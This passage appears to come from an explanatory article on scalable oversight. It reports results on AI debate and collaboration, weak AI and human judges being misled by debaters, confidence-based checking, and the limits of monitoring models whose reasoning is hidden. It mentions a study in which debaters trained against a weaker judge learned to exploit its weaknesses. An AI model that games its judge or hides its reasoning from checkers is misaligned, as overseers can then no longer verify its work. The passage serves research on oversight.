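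Some weak judges may do better when their advisers cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports an experiment in which two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. This improved results by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judge but lowered them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. These figures come from only one pair of advisers, and a second pair showed no significant difference between judges.

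### Checkers who are persuaded

A judge can also do worse after hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Gemma 3 4B was right 72.3% of the time before the debate and 47.5% afterwards, slightly worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, while GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%.

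Among people who had started out misinformed, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. It hardly changed when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. These percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would put the final score only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing. The debate clearly helped these people, but it did not make them reliable judges.

The difference between people and AI models is also smaller than the paper's title suggests. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, while most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve. When the researchers gave five of the stronger AI judges true or false beliefs in their prompts, all five started between 50% and 54%. Two of them then improved significantly, GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10.

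People were more often right when they were confident. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61% of all judgements made after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those where people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But only 28% of judgements reached that level, so a supervisor who relied only on those judgements would leave most of the work unchecked.

Training the author against a judge could make persuasion a bigger problem. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on maths but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Prover-verifier games are meant to counter this by retraining the verifier on convincing errors, but identifying those errors requires known answers.

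Even a careful checker can assess only the steps it can see. Roytburg and colleagues left out leading commercial models because the providers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A checker can still test a final answer that is a program or a complete proof, but it has much less evidence for judging a recommendation that can't be tested this way.
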